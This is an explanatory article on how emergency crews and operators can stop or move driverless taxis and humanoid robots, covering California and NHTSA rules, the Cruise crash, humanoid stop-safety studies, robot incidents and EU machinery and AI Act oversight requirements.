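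**Clearing an area** is the only method that deals with many cars at once. A local official sends the company an electronic message marking a zone, and the company must tell its cars to leave or avoid it for as long as the official specifies. The regulation gives the company two minutes to send that order but sets no deadline for the cars to be gone, and a car boxed in by other traffic cannot leave. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* wrongly describes the rule as clearing the cars within two minutes. The official must also have told the company beforehand that they want to use the system, and the company then has up to 30 working days to send them what they need, so a town has to arrange this before an emergency.

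### What the rules require

The California provisions on emergency crews took effect on 1 July 2026. The 30-second limit applies to both the hotline and the voice device at the car, and the person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. Under these rules, the hour on hold would have been a clear breach, but the cars would not necessarily have been moved any sooner, because the limit covers only the time until somebody answers.

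California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists access to manual override systems among the new requirements. But the regulation itself only requires that, if a car has an override system, police and firefighters can use it to immobilise or move the car. A company whose cars have none can rely on its remote staff instead. The company must train police and firefighters to use any override, but the clause does not specify how many. It also leaves out paramedics who belong to neither service, although an ambulance could not get through in Austin.

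Each company must also publish a plan explaining how crews can tell what mode the car is in, switch off self-driving and get the car off the road, alone or with remote staff. It must review the plan every year and update it after incidents. If a company performs badly, the state can reduce its fleet size, operating area or hours, or require it to put a person back in the car.

Three days after these provisions took effect, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. A phone call could not have moved some of them, because they had run out of power and needed towing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports. By 17 July, the mayor had asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*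 (2026).

NHTSA sent its letter to developers on 8 July, four days after the fireworks. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that a driverless car which cannot safely interact with emergency crews "is a danger to the general public". He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", called the failures a functional insufficiency, and summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month. In the letter, he gave no count of incidents and set no performance requirement, but he threatened enforcement against companies that do not act.

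The same agency is revising its vehicle standards, including those for brakes and gear shifting, so that companies may no longer need exemptions for individual vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way* raises the question of how emergency crews could disable a car without a brake pedal or an obvious switch in its place. The question matters because Waymo's current procedure depends on an officer being able to sit behind a steering wheel and drive. Federal law may also limit how California can respond. Requirements for equipment, such as the two-way voice device, may intrude on matters that NHTSA regulates, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

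Texas, like California, has tightened its rules on driverless fleets. The new rules require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

### When a car should stay where it is

Companies are under pressure to get their cars out of the way, but a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how moving a car can cause harm. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by General Motors' Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and began pulling over towards the kerb, as Cruise had designed it to do after minor crashes. The car dragged the woman underneath it for about 6 metres, reaching roughly 11 kilometres per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

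Anyone on the pavement could have seen that the car must not move. But the manoeuvre lasted only seconds, so even a hotline that answered within 30 seconds would have been too slow to help. The fix had to be in the software, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because regulators concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied withholding the video of the dragging from regulators.

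The industry calls a driverless car's safe state a "minimal risk condition", and the dispute is over where the car should be when it reaches that state. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as safe. California asks companies to describe how a car can stop under control after a failure, including by moving away from traffic "to the extent practicable". Moving away is sensible when a sensor fails or a traffic light is out, but after a collision the car first has to establish that nobody is underneath or in front of it.

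According to Waymo's guide, a car that detects a collision brakes to a full stop and alerts staff, and its motor also shuts down if an airbag has gone off. This avoids what happened to the woman in San Francisco, but it sometimes leaves a slightly damaged car in the road until somebody decides that it may move.

### Who should be able to drive it away

One reason to restrict the override is theft. The car is expensive and stands unattended in a public street, so if anyone could switch it to manual mode, a thief could drive it away, possibly with a passenger asleep in the back. Another reason is deliberate interference. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

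Waymo's design makes the car easy to hold still and hard to drive, which is also the right choice for a robot arm. But an ambulance crew behind a stationary taxi needs to move it, and the control they can use without permission only holds it still.

The restricted override also takes time, even when everything works. If Waymo takes 30 seconds to answer and a minute to check the officer's identity and give instructions, and the officer takes another 30 seconds to test the gears and pull away, the car blocks the road for two minutes. That assumes the officer knows the procedure. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers by December 2025 and now reports over 35,000, at more than 150 agencies, on its page for first responders. In San Francisco, 1,000 had taken its online training by the March hearing.

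Despite these serious efforts, the first person to arrive may not be one of the 35,000. A big fire brings in crews from towns without robotaxis. Procedures can differ between companies, and Waymo alone has separate guides for the Jaguar and its newer vehicle, the Ojai. A resident whose driveway is blocked while the house burns is even worse off, because the hotline is for emergency crews.

Completing a training course is also weak evidence that people can use what they learned. The California clause calls for training but for nothing like the validation test that the FDA expects for medical devices. Such a test would need only fifteen officers who took the course months ago, a parked taxi and a stopwatch.

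Other designs fall between an open override and a phone call. Fire engines could carry a physical key, which would avoid the wait for authorisation, though keys get lost and copied. Or the car could let anyone at the scene move it, but only a short distance at walking pace. At 1.5 metres per second, a car clears ten metres in about seven seconds, which is enough to let an ambulance past but of little use to a thief. The person moving it might still hit something, and a stranger could use the control to annoy passengers. But when a car only needs to be moved out of a lane, the risk of theft seems a weak reason to require authorisation, and the delay makes someone wait longer for the ambulance.

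### Whose job it is

Many emergency workers do not want to move the cars at all, so a better override would not satisfy them. Carroll told the San Francisco hearing that her colleagues were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. When Cooper pointed to Waymo's training programme, Mahmood replied that the company still seemed to expect the city's crews to do the work and was only offering to teach them to do it better.

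Police have always dealt with broken-down cars, but a human driver usually stays with the car and can at least steer while others push. Driverless taxis can also stop together on the same afternoon because they run the same software. Waymo does send out its own roadside teams, but when a city moves the cars for free, the company has less reason to pay for those teams or for more remote staff. Smith says that emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the industry.

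Addressing one complaint can worsen the other. Crews want an override that works at once, but the better it works, the more tempted a company is to leave crews to move its cars. Charging companies for each car that a public employee has to move would reduce that temptation while keeping the override. California already requires companies to report immobilised cars, so it would have some of the records it needs.

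The surest way to spare emergency crews is to keep the cars off the road. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 23 November 2026 ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Its cars had held up traffic during flooding the week before (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Pausing in advance works for a forecast storm but not for a sudden event such as a substation fire. In December 2025, Waymo was still carrying passengers when the mayor sent his first text about the fire engine.

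## Humanoid robots that cannot simply be switched off

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its software keeps adjusting the motors in its legs. The simplest kind of emergency stop cuts the power, which makes the robot fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A driverless taxi that loses power may block the street, but it stands on four wheels and stays where it is.

The danger grows with the robot's weight. The home robot NEO weighs 30 kilograms, but some humanoids are approaching 200 pounds (90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told the newspaper that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Digit 5, a new model from the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca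 irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but someone standing within two metres couldn't count on that. Makers told the Journal they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids.

A factory arm with its brakes on stays still without power or a working computer. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive, because it becomes harmless when its power fails. A walking robot's safe state is standing in balance, which lasts only as long as its motors, sensors and software keep working. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) call this difference the "fail-passive gap". They built a robot cell to find out exactly where the gap lies.

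### The part of the chain that nobody could certify

The robot was a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. It walked between two workstations, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube, in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor enclosed most of the space, and a light curtain covered the side where people could walk in. The stop worked in three stages:

1. **Detection.** The light curtain registers that a person or the robot has crossed it, or someone presses the emergency stop.
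2. **Evaluation.** A safety controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, sends the robot a stop command by radio.
3. **Reaction.** A program on the robot's own computer receives the command and tells the balancing software to bring the robot to a standing halt.

The robot then stays halted until someone clears the opening or releases the button, and confirms this on a screen. The robot also halts if it stops receiving valid messages from the controller.

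Ding and colleagues compared this with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, in which the last stage consists of two heavy-duty switches that cut the power. Engineers can use data on how long such switches last to calculate how often they fail dangerously, which is about 1.5 times in a billion hours. The whole chain fails dangerously about 7 times in a billion hours, which easily meets the requirement for grade e, the top of the reliability scale.

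Engineers can assess the first two stages of the G1's chain in the same way, but not the third. The robot's computer is ordinary commercial hardware, its balancing software is Unitree's own, and nobody has established how often either fails dangerously. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim a grade for the whole cell. Their result is useful because it rules out the sensors and the safety controller as the obstacle to certification, which means that better light curtains would not bring a certified humanoid any closer.

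The third stage is also harder to design than a switch. If the command arrives while both feet are on the ground, the robot can slow down quickly. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first. A sudden halt can itself tip the robot over. Even once the robot is standing, a software fault or a shove can still make it fall.

Even the type of stop is uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, in which the power goes off once the machine has stopped moving. But the G1 needs power to remain standing, which seems closer to category 2. They leave the classification open until someone has verified how the robot stops and whether its power ever goes off.

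They also tested four ways the robot could lose contact with the safety controller: switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection and stopping the controller itself. They tried each three times. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell.

This is encouraging, because any wireless robot will eventually lose its connection. But with only 12 trials, the true chance of a fall could still be as high as 22 percent. The trials also involved one robot doing one light task in one small space. Ding and colleagues have left reliability and stopping distances at different speeds to a follow-up study.

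### How far away people have to be

A light curtain protects people only if it is far enough from the danger. The international standard for placing such devices gives the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C

K is a person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres per second for someone walking. T is the time from when the person crosses the curtain until the machine is still. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. For the G1, T has six parts.

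| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 measured, up to 192 allowed |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 |

Including the measured radio delay, the longest times add up to 1.12 seconds, which Ding and colleagues round to 1.1. At 1,600 millimetres per second, the person's approach accounts for 1,600 × 1.12 = 1,792 millimetres, or about 1.8 metres. The allowance C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the thickness in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. C is zero for a curtain that detects a 14-millimetre finger and 128 millimetres for one that detects only objects of 30 millimetres or more.

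Even without C, the distance is greater than the cell's shorter side. A curtain along a long side would have to stand outside the cell even if the robot never left the opposite edge. With a curtain along a short side, the robot could use only the farthest 1.2 metres. To use the whole cell, the robot would need an empty strip 1.8 metres wide in front of the opening, which would make a compact workstation much less appealing.

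The 1.1 seconds is also too low for a worst case. The system accepts a radio delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, so a stop command could take that long to have any effect. Using this limit raises T to 1.27 seconds and the distance to 2.04 metres. The slowest communication trial took 1.3 seconds, which supports the higher figure.

The formula assumes that the dangerous machine stays in one place, but the G1 may be walking towards the person. If it approaches at 0.4 metres per second throughout T, it adds 0.45 metres with the measured delay and 0.51 metres with the limit, for totals of 2.24 and 2.55 metres. This slightly overstates the robot's movement, because the robot slows down before it stops. Ding and colleagues restrict the robot's speed and route to keep this extra distance small. A toppling robot can also hit someone about its own height away, which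 the formula doesn't include.

Nearly 90 percent of the 1.12 seconds is the robot's stopping time. A faster radio would shorten the safe distance by a few centimetres, while a robot that always stopped in 0.3 seconds would shorten it by more than a metre. The safe distance therefore depends mostly on the stopping time, which is the only part of the chain that nobody can certify. The 1.12 seconds also applies only when the light curtain triggers the stop. If a colleague has to notice the danger and press the button, their reaction time is added.

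### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A few months before the cell study, three of its four engineers worked with Carnegie Mellon University on a related question: at which moments can a humanoid stop safely at all? Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, start from a fixed stopping program that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. They define the chance of success as

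V(x) = Pr(x_T ∈ terminal for some T ≤ T_max, and x_t ∈ safe for all t from 0 to T | the stop starts in state x)

A state describes the robot at one instant, including its posture and movement. x_t is the robot's state t seconds into the stop, and the sign ∈ means "belongs to". V(x) is the probability that the robot reaches its final stance within the time limit without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't or forcing a joint past its limit. The state counts as safely stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold that the engineers choose. If 97 of 100 stops from some state would succeed, that state is safely stoppable when α is 0.95 but not when α is 0.99.

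Nobody can calculate V exactly for a robot with 29 joints, and measuring it by trial and error would break many robots. Sun and colleagues instead recorded a real G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They copied moments from 40 such recordings into a simulator and ran the stopping program from each one. They labelled a moment safe if the simulated robot reached the final stance, and unsafe if it fell or hit something.

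They then trained a neural network, which they call a monitor, to predict the label from the robot's state. Each label records only success or failure, but the training rewards the network for predicting the share of similar states labeled a success, so its output approximates V. Most moments are easy to classify, so after each round of training they took more samples from the parts of the task where the monitor had made its worst mistakes.

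Interrupting the robot was fairly safe while it was walking but risky while it was picking things up or putting them down. Failures were typically collisions rather than falls. The legs stayed still while an arm or the upper body hit something on the way to the final stance. An operator would probably expect walking to be riskier, since a robot standing at a bench looks much easier to stop than one in mid-stride.

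Sun and colleagues tested the monitor on five new recordings from the real robot. They compared their targeted sampling with sampling at regular intervals.

| Training data | Labelled moments | Safe moments recognised | Unsafe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 33 recordings | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Regular, 20 recordings | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Regular, 33 recordings | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

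With targeted sampling, the monitor recognised unsafe moments about as well as it did with regular sampling and far more labels, but it raised more false alarms. Out of 1,000 moments, 350 of them unsafe, the targeted monitor would catch 329 of the unsafe ones, miss 21, and raise false alarms at 195 of the 650 safe ones. The labels for the real recordings also came from the simulator, so these figures measure how well the monitor agreed with the simulator, not how often a real robot would have fallen or hit something.

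Floor friction also affects how well the monitor works. When Sun and colleagues increased the friction in the simulator, the share of unsafe moments that the monitor recognised fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent, because the robot tripped when its feet could no longer slip a little. A new floor polish could therefore make the monitor less reliable, even if the robot stayed the same.

The monitor could also stop the robot automatically before the robot enters a state from which it can't stop safely. This works only if the warning comes early, because once V is low, starting the stopping program is likely to cause the collision or fall that the monitor is meant to prevent.

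Sun and colleagues go further and argue that the monitor can meet SIL 2, the second of four levels on another scale of safety reliability. They base this on a setting that caught more than 99 percent of unsafe moments in simulation but also rejected 38 percent of safe ones. The argument is unconvincing because SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours for safety functions in frequent use. If unsafe moments occurred once an hour, a monitor that missed 0.6 percent of them would fail about once every 160 hours.

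A higher percentage would not be enough for certification, because V describes only the conditions in the simulator. Certification also requires evidence about events V does not cover, such as a broken sensor, a crash of the computer that runs the monitor, or a visitor grabbing the robot's arm, and about how the rest of the system responds to them. In the later cell study, Ding and colleagues write that a learned monitor can reduce the remaining risk but cannot by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

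### From a remote stop to a robot that kneels

Agility Robotics has already encountered some of these problems while serving paying customers. According to its *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop for safety. The company then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new risk of the robot falling on someone.

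Agility next put a safety controller inside the robot to step in if the main software made a mistake. The company also added a category 1 stop, so Digit could halt under control even if it lost its connection, and a control pendant that let the customer's staff intervene. By July 2025, Digit had an emergency stop button and a grade d safety controller, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025).

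Agility still didn't consider this enough to protect people nearby, so it kept its working robots behind barriers. In a talk reported by Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said that humanoids lacked even a basic red stop button. She also said that none were "cooperatively safe", meaning safe to share a space with a person when the two aren't handling the same object. She said wheeled warehouse robots keep people safe mainly by avoiding contact with everything, but a humanoid is useful because it touches things.

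Barriers protect people from humanoid robots but make the robots less practical. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with its own plexiglass walls, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). In September 2026, the company presented Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. The robot uses light and sound to warn people before it moves. If its sensors detect someone nearby, it can steer away, stop or sit down.

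*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Türkiye Gazetesi adds that the robot can switch off its motors when it sits. This sensibly addresses the fail-passive gap, because a robot that is already on the ground has little distance left to fall and so can do without power, as a factory arm can. The robot starts the movement itself, so nobody has to notice the danger or find a button.

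But kneeling helps only once the robot is down. It has to keep its balance on the way, perhaps starting in mid-stride with its full load of 50 pounds (23 kilograms). If kneeling took two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover more than three metres in that time. The robot also has to detect the person first, using artificial intelligence to interpret its sensor data. Frequent kneeling in a busy aisle would slow the work, which might tempt a manager to make the robot less cautious.

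The movement could also mislead people. Tangermann compares it to cowering in fear, and a worker who sees it may assume that the robot always detects people nearby. That worker might then walk up behind a Digit that has failed to detect them. A light that shows whether the robot has detected a person would inform workers better than the posture does.

Agility's customers have run its robots for more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal. Even if no safety function failed in that time, failures could plausibly still happen as often as once in about 22,000 hours. Grade d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. We also learn little from operating robots behind barriers about how people behave when the barriers are gone.

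Agility plans to start shipping Digit 5 in 2027 and is working on it with FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a pendant that lets a manager halt a robot and a system that gives Digit information from outside its own sensors. External sensors could alert the robot to a person coming round a corner whom it can't yet see. Only the person carrying the pendant can use it, and they must know which of many identical robots it controls.

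### Who could have stopped the dancing robot?

Most of the humanoids that alarmed the public in 2026 were entertaining people, with no barrier around them. In March, a video showed a robot knocking tableware and sauces about as it danced beside a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. Three employees held on to it while one repeatedly tried to shut it off with an app, according to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026). Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot carried on for another minute.

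Haidilao said that the robot was performing a programmed dance, not malfunctioning, and that staff had brought it closer to the table than usual because a guest asked. The robot continued its dance there without enough room. Fox Business reports that the restaurant attributed the incident to human error. Safety engineers would call this a use error, and the maker could easily have foreseen it, since guests will want a dancing robot to come closer.

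Diners had no obvious way to stop a humanoid robot that malfunctioned and scattered tableware during a restaurant performance. In *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, Jacobs quotes a viewer who asked why the robot had no big red button on its back. HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc* reports that Joanna Stern, a technology analyst for NBC News, said the robot should have an emergency switch but the staff did not seem to know how to use it.

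A button that cut the power might have caused a different accident. The robot could have gone limp in the employees' arms or fallen across a table, which at a hot pot restaurant may have boiling broth on it. The staff needed a control within reach that ended the dance and left the robot standing, and they needed practice using it.

In June, Prada (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot had worked "as intended". The Wall Street Journal places the incident in China. If the engineers were right, the fault was in letting a child stand within reach of a robot that was performing kicks. A small child can't be expected to recognise the danger, and even an alert adult with a remote control might be too slow to stop a kick once it has begun. Distance or a barrier would have protected the child without anyone having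 to react.

On 7 September, a robot in Shaoxing, China, kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand a few seconds after he started its program. He dodged another movement, recovered the remote and moved away, according to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026). Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he was not hurt. Neither outlet found evidence that the robot had decided to attack him.

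The robot knocked away the operator's means of stopping it, and he was the person best placed to stop it. An enabling device like the one on a factory pendant would protect against this if letting go made the robot stop while keeping its balance, instead of cutting the power. The operator would also have been safer if he had stood out of kicking range before starting the program.

Adevărul describes another case, in which a customer pushed a humanoid robot in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. The robot moved towards him and made several kicking movements before employees stopped it. The movements may have come from its program, from sensors that detected the push or from someone controlling it remotely, and the customer would have had no way of telling which.

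Unitree's new H2-X fell after a failed side flip at the company's own demonstration in October and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree intends the model for security and rescue work, where people may be lying or kneeling close to it.

Viral videos don't show how often such incidents happen, because people don't film the thousands of dances that go well. Agility argues that companies whose robots strike people at demonstrations have not made safety a priority. As a competitor, it has an interest in saying so, but the restaurant incident supports its case, because three adults were holding the robot and still couldn't stop it promptly.

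### A standard for robots that have to balance

Prather writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook robots that must balance and people without training. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards or cybersecurity.

ISO is now writing ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. It covers two-legged and four-legged robots, as well as wheeled ones that balance. A second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs. As with cobots, this division matters because a robot that stops safely in an open hall may hit a conveyor when it stops beside one.

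Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says that one of the main difficulties is making the rules clear without prescribing a particular technology. In June 2026, the text was still a committee draft. It must go through a wider round of comments and voting before final approval, and the Wall Street Journal reports that the panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. Digit 5 should therefore reach customers before the standard is published.

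Agility proposed the standard, and one of its employees leads the project within the American delegation. Makers know most about how their robots fall, so it would be hard to write good rules without them. But they also have a commercial interest in rules that their own designs can meet. To calculate a safe distance, customers need to know how long a robot takes to stop from the worst point in its stride. One useful test of the finished standard will be whether it requires makers to publish that time.

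The standard would not have applied to the restaurant, the child or the shop in Saratov. It covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. Robots in public places will fall under the ISO standard for service robots, which is unfinished. Members of the public, who have the least training, therefore have to rely on different rules from the factory workers for whom engineers are now solving the balance problem.

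### The case for wheels

Some companies avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, mounts long arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery and electronics. This keeps the centre of gravity low, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Wall Street Journal that the robot "will not fall". Neura Robotics, a German maker, has kept the legs but tries to control the fall. Its founder, David Reger, says that if its 80-kilogram humanoid can't recover its balance, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. That should reduce the area it could hit, though anyone right beside it would still be in danger.

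A little mechanics shows how much wheels can help. A robot with its feet or wheels in a fixed position starts to tip forward if it brakes harder than

a = g × b/h

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and b is how far the front edge of its base lies ahead of that point. Suppose a humanoid's centre of mass is 90 centimetres up and 12 centimetres behind its toes. It can brake at 1.3 metres per second squared, so stopping from 1 metre per second takes almost 0.8 seconds unless it takes another step. A wheeled robot with its centre of mass 40 centimetres up and 30 centimetres behind its front wheels can brake at 7.4 metres per second squared, if its tyres grip. It stops in 0.14 seconds.

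If that robot replaced the G1 in the Siemens cell, the longest response time would fall from 1.12 seconds to about 0.26, and the minimum distance would fall from 1.8 metres to about 0.5. More importantly, the last stage of the chain could again be a pair of switches and a brake, which engineers know how to certify.

Wheeled robots can still run over a foot, tip on a ramp or hit someone with their arms. Brad Porter, founder of the Californian company Cobot, told the Journal that his wheeled robots also move only at walking speed and have a limited grip. Legged robots can cope with stairs and rough ground. Noble Machines is developing a two-legged robot for mines and construction sites, and its co-founder Wei Ding argues that it could keep people away from toxic chemicals and heavy machinery. A robot's falls matter much less if nobody needs to be near it. Legs are much harder to justify for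 a robot that carries bins across a level warehouse floor among other workers.

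## European law on robots people can understand and stop

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require most companies that sell robots in the EU to make them understandable and controllable. It replaces a 2006 directive with no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a guide for manufacturers by the law firm Gowling WLG. Annex III sets out the safety requirements in numbered sections. A manufacturer must first assess the risks, including those from misuse it can reasonably foresee, and then meet every requirement that addresses a hazard its machine has.

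### What the robot has to tell people

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III, on ergonomics, requires makers to keep the operator's fatigue and stress to a minimum. For example, a machine should not set the pace of the work or need "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Bainbridge's control-room operators and Uber's test drivers both had jobs that involved this kind of monitoring.

The same section sets a duty for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately, for instance in words or gestures. It must also tell operators its plans, including "what it is going to do and why", in a form they find "comprehensible".

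This duty covers only operators, whom the European Union defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. A cleaner who wipes down the robot is therefore an operator, but one who just mops the floor beside it is only an "exposed person", meaning anyone in a zone where the machine could hurt them. The law does not require the robot's planned actions to be communicated to exposed persons who are not operators.

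The duty also depends on what "self-evolving" means, and the Regulation's definitions do not include the term. Many robots use neural networks that are trained before sale and do not change afterwards. Gowling WLG reads the related certification rules as covering any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function. On a narrower reading, a robot whose software no longer changes would not have to announce anything. The broader reading makes more sense, because a frozen network can be just as hard to predict as one that is still learning.

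Explaining why a robot is about to do something may be the hardest part, because a robot running a learned policy may have no stated goal to report. A fluent explanation that doesn't match the robot's next movement would not satisfy the duty, since it would not communicate what the robot plans. An inspector would have to compare many announcements with the movements that followed to detect such mismatches. A robot that announced every small movement would breach section 1.7.1.1, which forbids overloading operators with information.

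### Controls, stops and remote supervisors

Under section 1.2.2, people must be able to use the controls "without hesitation or loss of time and without ambiguity". Each control must move in a way that matches its effect, which rules out the confusion between left and right that OSHA describes. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. So a company employee driving a robot remotely could not disable the stop control used by someone standing next to it.

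Section 1.2.4.3 requires an emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. It must stop the danger as fast as possible "without creating additional risks". But section 3.3.3 exempts a mobile machine's travelling function from the rules on stopping in section 1.2.4. Instead, the machine must be able to slow down, stop and stay still safely at every speed, load and gradient its maker allows for.

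This exception helps makers of two-legged robots, because a normal stop under section 1.2.4 must end with power to the motors cut off. The exception also means that Annex III, read literally, does not require a robot driving itself down a corridor to have a red stop button, though the maker's risk assessment may still show that one is needed.

For autonomous mobile machines, section 3.2.4 introduces a supervisor who watches remotely, though not necessarily all the time. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and an alert when it needs help. They may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its working area, directly or through a camera. The machine must keep performing its own safety functions even while following the supervisor's orders.

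Where this section applies, a machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This prevents a company from leaving robots unattended, but it also means a network failure could stop a whole fleet at once, as the shortage of staff did to Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Under Section 1.2.6, a lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, so the maker also has to consider where the robots would stop.

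Section 1.2.1 requires a self-evolving machine to stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while it is learning. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its decisions, and the maker must ensure that these records are kept for a year. Their only purpose is to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so this clause gives an injured person no right to see them.

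### What Article 14 adds

The EU's AI Act has its own rules on human oversight, which apply to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the maker must enable the people assigned to this job to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
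- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The machinery rules on communication mostly cover what a robot will do next, while Article 14 also covers what it does badly. A worker who hears "turning left" can step to the right. If the worker also knows that the robot often fails to recognise someone crouching, they can warn a colleague who is tying a shoelace and may be in danger even though the robot has announced its route.

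### Which law covers which robot

Until July 2026, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation were both due to apply directly to robots with high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this to reduce overlap. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Its full high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, while products in Section B get matching requirements through their own laws. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to a factory robot. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

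Medical devices and radio equipment stay in Section A, while cars are in Section B, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that already fall under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. A home robot with Wi-Fi may therefore be outside the machinery rules, although it is unclear whether a humanoid counts as a household appliance.

| Robot | Main product law | How the AI Act's oversight rules reach it | When |
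|---|---|---|---|
| Factory or delivery robot with high-risk AI | Machinery Regulation | Through additions to Annex III | Regulation from 20 January 2027; additions by 2 August 2028 |
| Factory or delivery robot without high-risk AI | Machinery Regulation | They do not | Regulation from 20 January 2027 |
| Surgical robot with high-risk AI | Medical device law | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Home robot classed as radio equipment | Radio equipment law | Directly, if its AI is high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
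| Driverless car | Vehicle law | Through future changes to vehicle law | Not yet fixed |

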